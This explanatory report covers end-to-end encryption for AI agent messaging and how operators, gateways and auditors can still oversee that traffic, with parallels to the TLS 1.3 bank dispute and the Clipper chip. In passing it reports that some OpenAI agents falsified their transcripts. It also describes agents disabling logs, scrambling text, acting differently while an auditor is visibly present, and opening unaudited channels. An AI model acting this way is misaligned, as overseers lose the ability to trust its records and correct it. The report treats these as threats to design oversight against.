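MLS is optional in SLIM, and developers turn it on for each session. With MLS off, the routing nodes can read everything they forward. Knowing that a platform uses SLIM is therefore not enough to tell whether its messages are hidden from those nodes.

With MLS on, the nodes see ciphertext and a header that includes the source and destination, the session and message numbers, and the type of message. Addresses take the form organisation/namespace/service/instance, which can suggest what a message is about. For example, a message from a bicycle maker to "cableco/sales/brake-cables" is probably about buying brake cables. When agents use SLIM to call each other's functions, the function's name travels as message metadata, but Muscariello and colleagues promise encryption only for application content.

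Under ordinary A2A, the sales agent's machine has to accept connections from outside. With SLIM, the agent instead opens a connection to a routing node and receives its messages over that connection, so it can stay behind the company's firewall. This reduces the number of machines open to attack but adds another intermediary that can record which agents exchange messages.

### Signed offers with a purpose and an expiry

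In AgentMesh, both agents hold the key to each message, so either could have written it. The ciphertext and key therefore can't prove to a court that the sales agent received the €1.62 offer rather than inventing it. Chapman's draft, which places MLS messages inside ordinary A2A messages, has the sender sign the content as well, and that signature remains after the session keys are gone.

An agent's identifier in the draft is its public signing key, written as text. MLS also records a signing key for each group member, and the draft requires the two keys to match. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key package with the supplier's identifier and the attacker's own key, and the purchasing agent would have no cryptographic reason to doubt it. Chapman accepts the drawback that a thief needs only one key to join groups as the agent and sign offers in its name. The identifier also doesn't prove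 that the key belongs to the real cable supplier.

The signature covers the offer, a purpose such as "coordination:proposal", and usually an expiry. A sender can give the expiry as a date, a number of seconds, or both. If both are given, the earlier one applies. Chapman added this rule after tests exposed a bug in the draft's reference software that let a sender mark a message as short-lived and then extend it indefinitely by adding a distant date.

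Before acting on a message, the receiver must make six checks in this order:

1. The message has the required structure.
2. The signature is valid.
3. The signer is the same agent that sent the message through MLS.
4. The message has not expired.
5. The receiver has not already accepted it.
6. The receiver's own settings allow its purpose.

Chapman warns that the third check is easy to leave out. In a group of three, one member could send a genuine offer that another had signed, and the signature alone would not show who sent it this time. The fifth check stops an attacker from resending an approval to get a payment approved twice. The sixth check must take its list of permitted purposes from the receiver's own configuration, because otherwise a sender could approve itself.

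No check controls what the receiver does afterwards. Chapman says that a receiver can disregard a message's purpose and expiry after decrypting it, but argues that the signed record at least turns "an undetectable breach into an attributable one". That seems too generous, because the signature does not reveal that a breach has happened. If the supplier tells a competitor about the bicycle maker's March deadline, the signature would help in a lawsuit by proving which conditions the bicycle maker attached, but only once somebody has found out about the leak.

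Message expiry can work against oversight. Under the draft, receivers must not keep a message's content after it expires unless a separate legal duty requires them to. A supplier that follows this rule would delete plaintext that an auditor needs the following year, although a supplier could ignore the rule and keep everything. Operators with a duty to keep records would have to set up the exception before the first offer expires.

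Besides the usual metadata, carriers can see who joins or leaves a group, because the draft's Commits are public MLS messages, which are signed but not encrypted. Agents may also send signed offers in plaintext, though the draft forbids this for confidential content "where an MLS session can be established". An intermediary could exploit that wording by blocking session setup, unless the sender refuses to fall back to plaintext.

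### Drafts, software and users

None of the three designs is a finished standard, and neither A2A nor MCP requires any of them. Both protocols have been under the Agentic AI Foundation since A2A moved there on 17 August, Ghumare reports. The cryptography underlying the designs has been in use for much longer. Microsoft notes that WhatsApp and Signal use the protocol AgentMesh builds on, and that Cisco Webex uses MLS. The parts that are new for agents, such as knocks and purposes, don't have that record of use.

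Version 3.2.2 of the toolkit added encryption to AgentMesh on 25 April, according to Claw Times. Microsoft chose Signal's protocol over MLS because agents mostly communicate in pairs and a Python version with 61 tests already existed. The specification covers five programming languages, but the April draft still lacks the sample keys and results that developers need to check that their versions agree.

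SLIM seems the furthest along. AGNTCY announced version 1.0 in February, with libraries for Python and other languages and a Python package that runs A2A on top of SLIM. The announcement mentions "real-world deployments" but names none. The latest SLIM draft is dated 2 November and has four authors, all of whom work at Cisco. They submitted it as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardized TLS and MLS, so it does not have the IETF's endorsement.

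Chapman's draft is also an individual submission. It went through four versions between 28 July and 1 August and will lapse on 2 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. One open-source program implements it and runs on what Chapman calls a small public network. The encryption tests ran copies of that program against each other, which can miss errors that both copies share. Chapman found one such error while writing the draft. The program's documentation described a different message format from the one the program sent.

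### Ciphertext seized later

A competition authority that seized the broker's disks a year after the brake-cable deal would no longer find the messages if the broker had run an AgentMesh relay with the default settings. A broker that had archived everything, or an agency that had intercepted the traffic, would have the ciphertext but would still need the keys to read it.

The authority could then order both operators to hand over their agents' keys. If the agents had encrypted everything with one long-lived key, the authority could use it to decrypt the whole year's archive. With forward secrecy, the archive would stay encrypted even if the operators complied in full. The authority could use an agent's identity key to pose as that agent from then on, but neither the Double Ratchet nor MLS would let it derive last year's message keys from that key. It would have to look for old keys that still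 existed, such as those stored for messages that never arrived, or a chain key in an old disk backup.

Someone who stores the encrypted messages may also be able to read them later. AgentMesh and Chapman's draft both use X25519, an elliptic-curve form of Diffie–Hellman. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the agents' secrets from the public values, even if the agents had deleted those secrets. Microsoft plans a quantum-resistant key exchange for version 3 of its protocol. SLIM's draft offers quantum-resistant key material for the links between routing nodes, but this does not by itself protect the MLS encryption between agents. Few people will care about the price of brake cables by the time such a quantum computer exists, but a secret manufacturing process could still be valuable.

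Forward secrecy protects only ciphertext that others have copied. If the procurement company logs every offer in readable form, the authority can ask for the log, and a thief who breaks into it gets the same year of messages. If the company keeps no log, nobody can review the negotiation a year later.

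## How operators read encrypted traffic at endpoints and gateways

An operator can log everything its own agent sends and receives without weakening the encryption, because the agent works in plaintext. The operator can copy each outgoing message before the agent's program encrypts it, and each incoming one after the program decrypts it.

An agent that can edit files on its machine may be able to falsify its own log, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts. The operator can avoid this by giving the keys to a separate program that the agent cannot change. The agent hands plaintext to this program, which logs, encrypts and sends it, so the agent cannot use that channel without leaving a copy. The agent could still scramble its text first, but the operator would find gibberish in the log and know to investigate.

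### AgentMesh's policy and audit layer

AgentMesh surrounds its encryption with what Microsoft calls a governance layer. This layer, not the encryption code, determines whether a message may go out or come in.

The layer starts with the knock, a signed request that an agent sends before a session. The receiving side checks that the caller has an active registration, a high enough trust score and the permissions the task needs, and that its own policy allows the stated action. It can then accept the session on narrower terms than the caller requested. In Microsoft's refund example, the caller also asks to read customer records, but the sample reply allows only the payments, for at most 100 messages and one hour. The signed knock could be useful evidence if the caller later does something else, but a dishonest caller can state an acceptable purpose. The caller also sets the minimum trust score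 in the knock, so a careful recipient would set its own.

Further checks run on every message once the session is open. None of them involves the text.

| Stage | What the policy engine or log receives |
|---|---|
| Before sending | Both agents' identities, the purpose from the knock, the message number, the age of the session |
| After decryption | Both identities and a hash of the plaintext |
| Audit record | Both identities, direction, message and session identifiers, the decision, the time |

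The check before sending could stop the purchasing agent from contacting a banned supplier or sending a 101st message, but not from revealing its €1.85 limit.

The hash in the second row is a fixed-length fingerprint that the SHA-256 function computes from the text. A policy engine can compare it with the fingerprints of known messages, for example to block exact copies of a malicious instruction. But changing a single character produces an entirely different hash, so the engine can't use it to look for a price, a password or a paraphrase. The hash also doesn't fully hide the text, because someone who can guess a short message can use its hash to confirm the guess. The audit record leaves out even the hash, so an auditor who received a copy of the €1.62 offer could not use the record to check that the copy was genuine.

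A month of these records would show, for example, that the two agents exchanged 14 messages on a Tuesday and that the policy engine allowed all of them. That helps an operator notice when an agent suddenly starts messaging unfamiliar agents. To learn why the agent agreed to €1.80, the operator has to add its own log. This should not be hard, since the code that computes the hash already has the plaintext and could also pass it to a content filter or an encrypted store.

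Even a content filter would miss some leaks if it checked messages one at a time, and Microsoft lists this as a known limitation of the current layer. For example, a sales agent could ask ten innocent questions about factory schedules and work out from the answers how badly the bicycle maker needs the cables by March.

AgentMesh is not unusual in leaving message content out of its audit log. King and colleagues say an agent's log must record the time, the agent, its principal, the chain of delegation, the operation and the decision, among other things, but they do not list message content. One reason to leave it out is that engineers share logs freely, and a log full of prices and customer names is dangerous to share. An operator could keep a metadata log that many employees can search and a separate store of content that only a few can open.

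### Choosing an agent's contacts

Some oversight doesn't require reading messages. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users decide who may contact their agents. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents, along with the contact policy that each user writes for each of their agents.

To contact the sales agent, the purchasing agent sends a request to the Provider. If the sales agent's policy allows the contact, the Provider returns an address and a one-time key, which the two agents use to derive a shared key. The sales agent uses the shared key to encrypt an access token that has an expiry time and a request limit. The purchasing agent attaches the token to each later request and sends the request directly to the sales agent over TLS. Once the token runs out, the purchasing agent must get another one-time key from the Provider.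 The Provider never carries the messages, but Syros and colleagues assume that it may be curious and may observe metadata.

This design limits how long a captured agent can do damage. If an attacker takes over the purchasing agent, its user can deactivate it, and the Provider will stop issuing keys to it. But agents use their tokens without involving the Provider, so a token issued an hour earlier would presumably still work until it expired or reached its limit. Shorter-lived tokens would stop working sooner, but agents would have to contact the Provider more often. Syros and colleagues tested the system on agents that scheduled meetings, submitted expense reports and wrote documents together, and found little slowdown.

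SAGA's threat model includes attackers who persuade users to add a malicious agent to a contact policy, but SAGA cannot protect a user who does so. SAGA also keeps no record of messages between permitted agents, so the user would still need a log at the endpoint.

### Where an operator's log runs out

The procurement company's log covers only its own end, so it leaves out the sales agent's dealings with the warehouse system and other customers. The bicycle maker, which rents its agent, controls neither end. It can count on a copy of the log only if its contract provides for one, and it should ask for the tool results and the model's instructions too.

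AgentMesh saves a session in a file that contains the agent's current private key and chain keys, so an attacker who can read the file can decrypt new messages and forge convincing ones. An attacker who controls the whole machine can also switch off the log. Operators can limit the harm by immediately sending each log entry to a second machine, which lets the agent's machine add entries but not change or delete them. Entries from before the break-in would then survive, though nobody should trust the later ones.

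The log also undoes part of the encryption's protection, because a thief who copies it can read the messages without any keys. TeleMessage, for example, sold modified versions of Signal and other messaging apps that sent a copy of each message to an archive, so that customers could comply with record-keeping rules. Its users included senior US officials. In May 2025 a hacker broke into its systems and obtained the contents of some customers' messages. The hacker did not have to break Signal's encryption between the phones, because TeleMessage's server handled readable copies. An operator that sends its agents' conversations to an outside archive takes a similar risk, and an archive that serves many operators is a more attractive target than any single operator.

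Authorities may also want access to archives. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from February 2025 that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups. By offering backups as a convenience, Apple created another place where someone could get at private messages without breaking the encryption between phones.

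An operator still needs a log to explain what its agent did. It can encrypt every entry with a public key and keep the matching private key off the network. A thief who broke into the logging server could then read new messages as they arrived but not those already stored. The operator can also keep fewer records. For example, it probably needs the final quote for years, but it may not need every draft.

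### Does an AI model count as an end?

Most agents pass decrypted text to a model on another company's server, so it isn't obvious whether that company counts as part of the recipient of an end-to-end encrypted message.

Knodel and colleagues studied this problem in chat apps that have built-in AI assistants. They define an "end" as the sender or a recipient of a message, and an "endpoint" as that user plus their messaging devices. Anyone else is a third party, including the chat platform and any company working for it. If Bob writes to Alice and her phone sends his message to a cloud model for a summary, the company that runs the model is a third party. If Alice asks a cloud assistant about the weather, she is writing to the assistant, so Knodel and colleagues do not count its provider as a third party to her question.

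Knodel and colleagues conclude that an AI feature can be compatible with end-to-end encryption only if no third party can see or use a user's content and the feature uses it solely to fulfil that user's requests. They prefer models that run on the user's own physical device. Their definition of local excludes private containers in a cloud, so it would exclude nearly every agent that a business rents. In principle, a cloud model could use fully homomorphic encryption to compute on ciphertext without decrypting it, but they cite an estimate that this would cost about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model.

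The purchasing agent falls somewhere between Alice's phone and the weather assistant. The supplier knows it is negotiating with software and can expect some model to read its €1.70 offer. But it didn't choose the model provider, may not know which company that is, and has no say in how long the provider keeps the text. It seems more useful to count the provider as a third party than as part of the recipient, even though the agent can't work without it. Otherwise, a recipient could turn any contractor into an "end" by sending it the messages. If the provider is a third party, most agents today do not have end-to-end encryption in the strict sense.

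Knodel and colleagues recommend that messaging providers qualify any claim of end-to-end encryption if a third party uses message content by default. Microsoft promises in its specification that only the two communicating agents can decrypt messages. This is accurate about the keys, but a supplier could easily take it to mean that no other company sees the text.

People who chat with each other increasingly can't be sure what else reads their messages. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* (2026) points out that an assistant on the recipient's phone can read a message after decryption, and that the sender has no way to know. The sender's own privacy settings don't prevent this.

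### Gateways that decrypt and re-encrypt

A company with hundreds of agents may prefer to inspect their traffic at one gateway instead of on every machine. The agent's TLS connection then ends at the gateway, which decrypts each message, inspects it and sends it on over a second TLS connection. For incoming connections, the company can load its servers' certificates and private keys into the gateway. For outgoing ones, it can set up its agents to trust certificates that the company issues itself.

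A gateway receives each message before the recipient does, so unlike a log, it can hold back a reply that contains a password, for example. King and colleagues also describe gateways that translate between agent protocols, which must be able to read at least the parts they translate. The drawback is that everyone's plaintext passes through one machine.

King and colleagues set conditions for this kind of inspection. Companies should decrypt at known checkpoints instead of secretly tapping the line, log each inspection, and tell all parties about any arrangement for sharing keys. The gateway must encrypt the traffic again after inspecting it. The people in charge of security policy on both sides must know about and consent to the inspection.

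Editing a signed message invalidates its signature. If the supplier's gateway removes an employee's phone number from a signed offer, the sales agent's signature no longer matches the text, so the purchasing agent should reject the message. The gateway can sign the edited version, but the draft then requires it to preserve verifiable evidence of the original signature. The simplest evidence is the original message, which would require the gateway to store the phone number it removed.

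### The banks and TLS 1.3

Companies have argued about this kind of access before. Up to version 1.2, TLS allowed a server to set up all its sessions with one long-lived RSA key. RSA is a public-key method in which anyone can encrypt a number for the server. In an example with small numbers, the server publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 private. A client picks the secret 4, computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The server raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and finds the remainder, which is the secret 4. Both sides derive the session's keys from that secret.

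With some encryption methods, anyone who has a server's private key can decrypt its traffic, even from a recording made years ago. Banks used this to monitor their own networks. They gave copies of their servers' private keys to monitoring devices, which received a copy of the traffic and decrypted it without slowing or interrupting the original connection.

The IETF's working group removed this method from TLS 1.3 and made ephemeral Diffie–Hellman the main replacement. Both sides choose new secrets for each session and then discard them, so a copy of the server's long-term key no longer decrypts the traffic. The change gave TLS 1.3 forward secrecy, but it also stopped the banks' monitoring devices from decrypting TLS 1.3 sessions.

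On 22 September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a financial industry association, asked the group to delay the standard until it found a workable alternative. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. In his letter, which Kenny Paterson (2016) quoted in full in his reply, Kennedy explained that banks decrypted internal traffic to detect intruders, malware and fraud, and to trace faults through many layers of systems. The law also required them to keep certain employees' communications, including those of broker-dealers, in a form investigators could retrieve and read.

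BITS had considered the alternatives and rejected them:

- **Monitoring at the endpoints.** A bank would have to keep monitoring software working on every machine, which is much harder than looking after one device on the network. An employee under supervision could also tamper with software on their own computer.
- **Exporting the key of each session.** A busy server creates a huge number of keys, and nobody knows in advance which session will matter.
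- **Decrypting and re-encrypting in the middle.** This adds delay, more keys to manage and another thing that can break at each point where the bank wants to look.

Paterson answered "no", saying that the group was trying to build a more secure internet. He added that the banks were late, since the group was on its fifteenth draft and had dropped the RSA method about a dozen drafts earlier.

### A key that stays the same

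In July 2017, the banks' supporters responded with *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017), which proposed that a server in a data centre reuse its secret Diffie–Hellman value instead of choosing a new one for each session.

Suppose a server always uses the secret 13 with the earlier numbers, 5 and 23. One client picks 8, sends 16 and gets the shared key 3. Another picks 3, sends 10 and gets the shared key 15. A monitoring device that has the server's secret, or a thief who steals it, can compute both keys by raising 16 and 10 to the 13th power and taking the remainder after dividing each result by 23.

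Supporters argued that regulated companies would otherwise send plaintext around their data centres, which would be worse. Opponents replied that companies could instead read the traffic at their own endpoints. When the chairs of a meeting that month asked participants to hum if they wanted to work on the subject, the room was "evenly split", according to Russ Housley (2017), who co-wrote the proposal.

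*TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, October 2017) proposed a version that required the consent of both client and server. This answered the complaint that a server could expose its clients without asking them, but it raised another because the two sides would announce their agreement in the connection itself, where any network along the way could see it and treat the traffic differently. An opponent might fear that a network would let through only the connections it could read.

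When the group met again in March 2018, Stephen Farrell opened by asking why they were there when there had been "no consensus" (IETF, 2018). Tony Rutkowski (2018), who followed the session remotely, thought the supporters had explained the need well but concluded that the IETF would not take on the work. Another participant said it was premature to weaken TLS because nobody had yet properly analysed the alternatives that the banks called too expensive.

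### ETSI's variant and the objections

BITS took the idea to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which published a version called eTLS in October 2018. In its *Liaison statement*, the IETF objected to the name and reminded ETSI that in August 2017 it had said it had no plans to use "TLS" for its own work. ETSI renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security, or ETS.

ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019) describes ETS, in which the server reuses a Diffie–Hellman key across many sessions and shares it in advance with the monitoring devices. Companies can replace the key automatically to limit how much traffic each key can decrypt. Any ordinary TLS 1.3 client can connect. The server's certificate should include a notice that names who may receive the key, individually or by role. An optional variant omits the notice if the client's operator has learned of the monitoring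 some other way.

ETSI classifies the access ETS provides as one-sided, since the other endpoint can only accept it or end the connection. The access also applies to the entire data stream, so a company can't use ETS to decrypt the delivery dates in a connection without also decrypting the prices.

EFF, a digital-rights group, called ETS "snake oil". Its main objection was the loss of forward secrecy, which means that one stolen key opens every session that used it. It also feared that public websites would adopt the weaker method, deliberately or by accident, and expose billions of people. EFF considered the method unnecessary because a company that controls its servers can log the data there and leave out things like passwords, which a device that decrypts everything would capture. *TLS clients reject static DH* (Gillmor, December 2018) went further and proposed that clients refuse to connect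 to servers that use the method.

EFF was right that an endpoint log can be more selective, but its argument doesn't fully address the banks' concern. A log contains only what its designer thought to record, while a recording of the network traffic contains everything that crossed the line, including messages from a machine whose log an intruder has switched off. This helps a company investigate a break-in, but the advantage comes from having an independent copy of the traffic, which a company can keep without giving up fresh keys.

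### NIST's practice guide

The agenda for the July 2017 meeting had also included a plan by NIST, the US standards institute, to build the static-key proposal in a laboratory. Eight years later, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published NIST's final guide to reading TLS 1.3 traffic inside a company. Its authors include staff of JPMorgan Chase and US Bank, as well as two of the five authors of the 2017 proposal. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes three methods that the team built with commercial products:

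| Method | How it works | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keys with a limited lifetime | A central system gives the server and the decryption device a new Diffie–Hellman key for each period | All recorded sessions from the periods whose keys the thief steals |
| Exported session keys | Software on the server copies each session's key to the decryption device and a central store | Any recorded session whose key is in the store |
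| Break and inspect | A device ends the TLS connection, reads the traffic and opens a new connection | Traffic that passes through while the thief controls the device, and the ability to pose as the servers |

The first method, which changes keys frequently, is close to one the IETF declined to standardize. NIST added some protection for companies that decrypt recorded traffic later. The analysis system sends a session's details to the central key store, which calculates and returns that session's key. The analysts therefore never hold the server's key, which would decrypt every other session from the same period.

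NIST states that exporting session keys maintains forward secrecy, which is true if a thief steals only the server's long-term key. But the central store holds the session keys that forward secrecy is meant to destroy, so anyone who can open the store and has a recording of the traffic can read it. NIST's builds encrypt the stored keys under a master key controlled by a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. The store can also get very large because every connection adds a key.

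Some IETF participants did not welcome the project. After NIST released a preliminary draft, Preuß Mattsson (2024) insisted that companies should meet any need for visibility "within the endpoints themselves". He wanted anyone viewing the data to authenticate first and see as little of it as possible. The telecom industry had begun discussing standard "virtual taps" that would work this way. This suggests that the dispute was more about where to read traffic than whether a company may read its own.

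### Which agent traffic the precedent covers

The banks asked to read traffic on their own networks. ETSI says the need generally arises where the same organisation controls both client and server. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* restricts its techniques to "information exchanges within enterprise environments". Rented machines can still qualify, because NIST's earlier description of the project's scope included data centres hosted by a third party or public cloud provider.

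The precedent therefore applies when a company's agents communicate with each other or with the company's own tools. When the supplier's sales agent queries the supplier's stock database for the number of cables left, the supplier can use any of NIST's methods to read the exchange. The precedent would also have applied to OpenAI's message board.

ETSI's design only partly covers the negotiation between the two companies. It allows for outside clients, but their ordinary TLS 1.3 connection ends at the edge of the company's network, and the reusable keys protect only the traffic inside. The supplier could read the €1.62 offer once it arrived, but it could already do that as the recipient's operator. The design doesn't let the procurement company or the broker see anything new.

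These methods reveal much less when messages are end-to-end encrypted. After a gateway removes the TLS layer from an AgentMesh message, the content is still encrypted. To read it, the operator could export every message key from the agent, or send the gateway a chain key, which would work until the conversation changed direction. The operator could also let the gateway hold the agent's keys and act as the endpoint, with ordinary TLS between the gateway and the agent. For most operators, a log next to the agent is probably simpler than any of these.

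The banks' objections to endpoint logs are also weaker for AI agents. A bank has thousands of laptops and servers of different ages, but an operator can start all its agents from the same software package, with logging built in. A gateway's delay matters less when the model takes several seconds to write a reply. Tampering is still a concern, since an agent with broad control over its machine could disable the logging, much as a trader could disable the monitor on a laptop. Coverage is also still a problem because employees may run agents that the company doesn't know about, though a gateway would at least reveal that those agents exist.

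ETSI lets one side allow monitoring of the connection without the other's agreement, while King and colleagues require consent from both. Neither rule can stop an operator from secretly copying its own agent's plaintext. A purchasing agent could read an ETS notice in a certificate and refuse to continue, but it could not tell from a missing notice whether anyone else reads the messages.

In the TLS dispute, the banks never asked for a way to read traffic between two other companies. A competition authority that wants to read the brake-cable negotiation without going through either operator therefore can't cite their case as a precedent. It would need its own key or someone willing to supply one.

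## Giving an auditor or authority its own key

An auditor with its own key can read agents' messages without relying on an operator's log. The agents can attach a copy of each message's key for the auditor, or admit the auditor to the conversation as a member. A messaging service can also add a reader secretly, and several organisations can each hold part of a key so that none of them can read messages alone. These designs differ in which messages the reader can open, who notices the reader's access, and what a thief gains by stealing a key.

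### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary programme for encrypting phone calls in a way that let the US government decrypt them. It relied on key escrow, which means depositing a copy of a decryption key, or parts of it, with a third party. NIST (1993) proposed putting the encryption on a chip, known as the Clipper chip, inside "relatively inexpensive" devices that attach to telephones.

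Two phones containing the chip encrypted each call with an 80-bit session key. Before the conversation began, each chip sent the other a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, a copy of the session key encrypted with the chip's own "unit key", and a 16-bit checksum, a short value for detecting errors and changes. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared.

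To listen to a call, the police would go through these steps:

1. Record the encrypted call and its access field.
2. Decrypt the field with the family key and read the chip's serial number.
3. Send the serial number to two escrow agents, each of which returns one component of that chip's unit key.
4. Combine the components, decrypt the session key with the result, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

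The US Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named NIST and a division of the Treasury as the escrow agents. An agency had to certify to both that it was conducting a lawful wiretap, and state who had authorized the wiretap and for how long.

Suppose each of the two components had four bits instead of 80. One agent holds 1011 and the other holds 0110. The combined key has a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1101. Someone who steals only 1011 learns nothing about the key, because the missing component could be any of 16 values and each would produce a different key.

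A thief with both components could decrypt every call ever made with the chip, including calls recorded years earlier, because NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required that the unit key be set once and never changed. The thief could also decrypt what the other person said, since both directions of a call used the same session key. The Department of Justice promised that the police's decryption device would stop working for a chip when the wiretap authorization ended, but this safeguard depended entirely on the device, because the chip's key stayed the same. Callers knew that their phones had an escrow feature, but they would get no signal on the line when somebody used it.

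### The flaw that Blaze found

The police could decrypt a call only if the caller's chip had sent a genuine access field, so Clipper chips were designed not to decrypt anything until they received a valid one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this safeguard on a related card that the National Security Agency had given him.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field contained the right session key. It could check only the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that a sender could use the government's strong encryption without giving the police access, by trying fake fields until finding one that the receiving chip would accept.

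Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without this flaw. The escrow agents would have had to protect a growing database of keys, an obvious target for anyone who wanted to listen in. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt at almost no cost. Only AT&T produced a full product based on the system, and its devices sold for over $1,000 each. By the end of the decade, the government had given up on key escrow.

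### Escrow for agents' messages

Agents could use escrow without a special chip. The purchasing agent would encrypt its €1.62 offer with a fresh message key, then encrypt that key with an auditor's public key and attach the result. The broker would carry both but could not read either. Messages sent this way would lose forward secrecy, because an auditor who later obtained one from the broker's archive could open it with the matching private key, even if both agents had deleted their own keys.

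This version would cost little, so Blaze's objection about expensive hardware is weak. Designers could also avoid the flaw he found by having the sending agent encrypt the message key with a method the receiving agent can repeat. The receiver, which has the same message key, would repeat the encryption and reject the message if the results differed. This check catches one dishonest agent but not two that cooperate, since the receiver could skip it. Two such agents could also encrypt their text with their own key before the escrow system handles it, which no design that gives a third party a key can prevent.

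Public-key escrow makes key theft worse in one respect. Clipper's escrow agents needed a separate unit key for every chip, but thousands of software agents could share one public key, and anyone who stole the matching private key could read all their escrowed messages. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, called a global key under government control "catastrophically dumb", although both worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and wanted a way to read encrypted messages. An auditor can limit the damage by using a different key for each contract and replacing each key monthly, which was impossible with Clipper's fixed keys.

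### An auditor in the group

The agents can instead add the auditor to their conversation as a member. In Messaging Layer Security (MLS), each change of membership starts a new epoch with fresh keys. Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues state in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* that MLS does not support adding or removing a member without informing all the others.

Suppose the purchasing agent and the sales agent begin alone, then bring in an auditor for part of the brake-cable negotiation:

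| Epoch | Members | Message | Can the auditor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two agents | Offer of €1.62 | No |
| 2 | Two agents and the auditor | Counteroffer of €1.70 for 30,000 | Yes |
| 3 | Two agents | Acceptance | No |

The purchasing agent starts epoch 2 by adding the auditor. Like any new member, the auditor gets no earlier secrets, so it can't decrypt the first offer even if it has a copy of the ciphertext. To end the audit, the purchasing agent encrypts a fresh secret for the sales agent alone, and the auditor can't compute the keys of epoch 3 without that secret.

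The auditor can usually tell if it has missed a message between two that it received. Each sender numbers its messages, and the broker cannot alter the numbers. If the auditor receives the sales agent's fourth and sixth messages, it knows that a fifth exists. Signatures alone would not reveal the gap. The numbering does not help if the last message is missing, because no later message follows it.

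An auditor that joins late could still get the earlier messages from one of the agents. MLS has no function for this, but an application can add one. Wire, which makes an encrypted messenger, has a "history client" that receives key material for past messages so that newly added devices can read them. Someone has to store that material, and a thief could steal it, so it seems simpler to admit the auditor before the first offer. Similarly, an auditor that loses its keys in a crash can rejoin as a new member but cannot read what the agents sent in the meantime.

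### Who controls the auditor's place

MLS itself lets any member add or remove another, so the sales agent could remove the auditor just before discussing something the auditor might object to. Beurdouche and colleagues leave it to each application to restrict these powers, and warn that members can lose contact with each other if their software applies different rules.

Chapman's draft for encrypting A2A messages has an optional rule that only one member, the "designated committer", may change the group. The draft has no auditor role, but the committer could admit an auditor as an ordinary member. If the supplier's agent were the committer, the supplier could end the audit at any time by removing the auditor. The two companies could instead make the auditor the committer, so that neither agent could expel it. The auditor could then admit others, though both agents would see them join.

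An auditor may not notice at once that it has been expelled. Chapman requires the committer to announce a removal to every remaining member but not to the one removed, which could mistake the silence for a pause in the negotiation. Muscariello and colleagues describe how members of SLIM, the messaging network developed at Cisco, regularly send each other short signals that they are still online, so an auditor would presumably notice when those stopped. SLIM's moderator can invite an auditor in the same way as any other participant, while with AgentMesh's pairwise sessions, one of the agents would have to forward every message to the auditor separately.

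MLS also lets an outsider, such as an auditor, join a group without waiting to be added, if a member has published certain information about the group. The members could agree to let only the auditor join this way, which would allow spot checks. However, they would see the auditor join, so an agent could behave well while it was present and misbehave at other times. If the auditor joined every session at the start, the agents could not tell from its presence when it was paying attention.

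An auditor's membership covers only one group. MLS doesn't stop the same two agents from opening another group without the auditor, or from writing to each other by another route. The operators can block many of these routes, but an auditor who suspects the operators themselves can't rely on them to do so.

### Stealing the auditor's keys

What a thief can read depends on which of the auditor's secrets the thief gets. Beurdouche and colleagues go through the cases:

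| Stolen secret | What the thief can read |
|---|---|
| The key of one message | That message |
| The current secret in one sender's chain | That sender's messages from then until the epoch ends |
| The group's secrets for an epoch | Every message in that epoch |

A thief who copies everything the auditor holds for the group can keep reading the group's messages in later epochs until the auditor replaces its keys. If the thief also impersonates the auditor in the protocol, the other members may have to remove the auditor to lock the thief out.

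An auditor is especially exposed because it mostly receives messages and rarely sends them. Beurdouche and colleagues recommend requiring members that aren't sending anything to update their keys, and removing members that stay idle too long. An auditor that checked in once a month could look like an abandoned device. The auditor should update its keys on a schedule, and under Chapman's rule it would need the committer's help to do so, because only the committer may put a change into effect.

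Membership also lets the auditor send messages in its own name as well as read them. MLS does not stop one member from resending another's message within the same epoch to make it look new, so an auditor, or a thief with its keys, could repeat the purchasing agent's order for 20,000 cables. Neither could change the order to 30,000 without invalidating the purchasing agent's signature. Chapman's requirement that receivers reject any message they have already accepted would stop the repeated order.

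The auditor's stored messages may be a greater risk than its keys. An auditor that belongs to 500 groups has separate secrets for each, so stealing one group's secrets doesn't expose the other 499. But if the auditor keeps readable copies of every conversation on one server, a thief who breaks in gets all 500, including old messages. Chapman's expiry rule would normally apply to these copies too, which would limit what a thief could find.

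### A member nobody sees

Levy and Robinson proposed that, on receiving an authorized request, the company running a messaging service add the police to a chat or call as an extra participant and suppress the notice that normally appears. The company could do this because it usually controls the identity system, which users' phones use to look up which keys belong to whom. The messages would remain end-to-end encrypted, but the police would also receive and decrypt them. Levy and Robinson compared this with early digital telephone exchanges, many of which used their conference-call function for wiretaps. They wanted an employee of the service to help carry out each request, which would limit how often governments could use the method.

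The secret participant could read only what people sent after it joined. It would not need a database of everyone's keys, and a thief who stole its keys for one chat could read only that chat. But a thief who took over the system for adding participants could join any conversation on the service.

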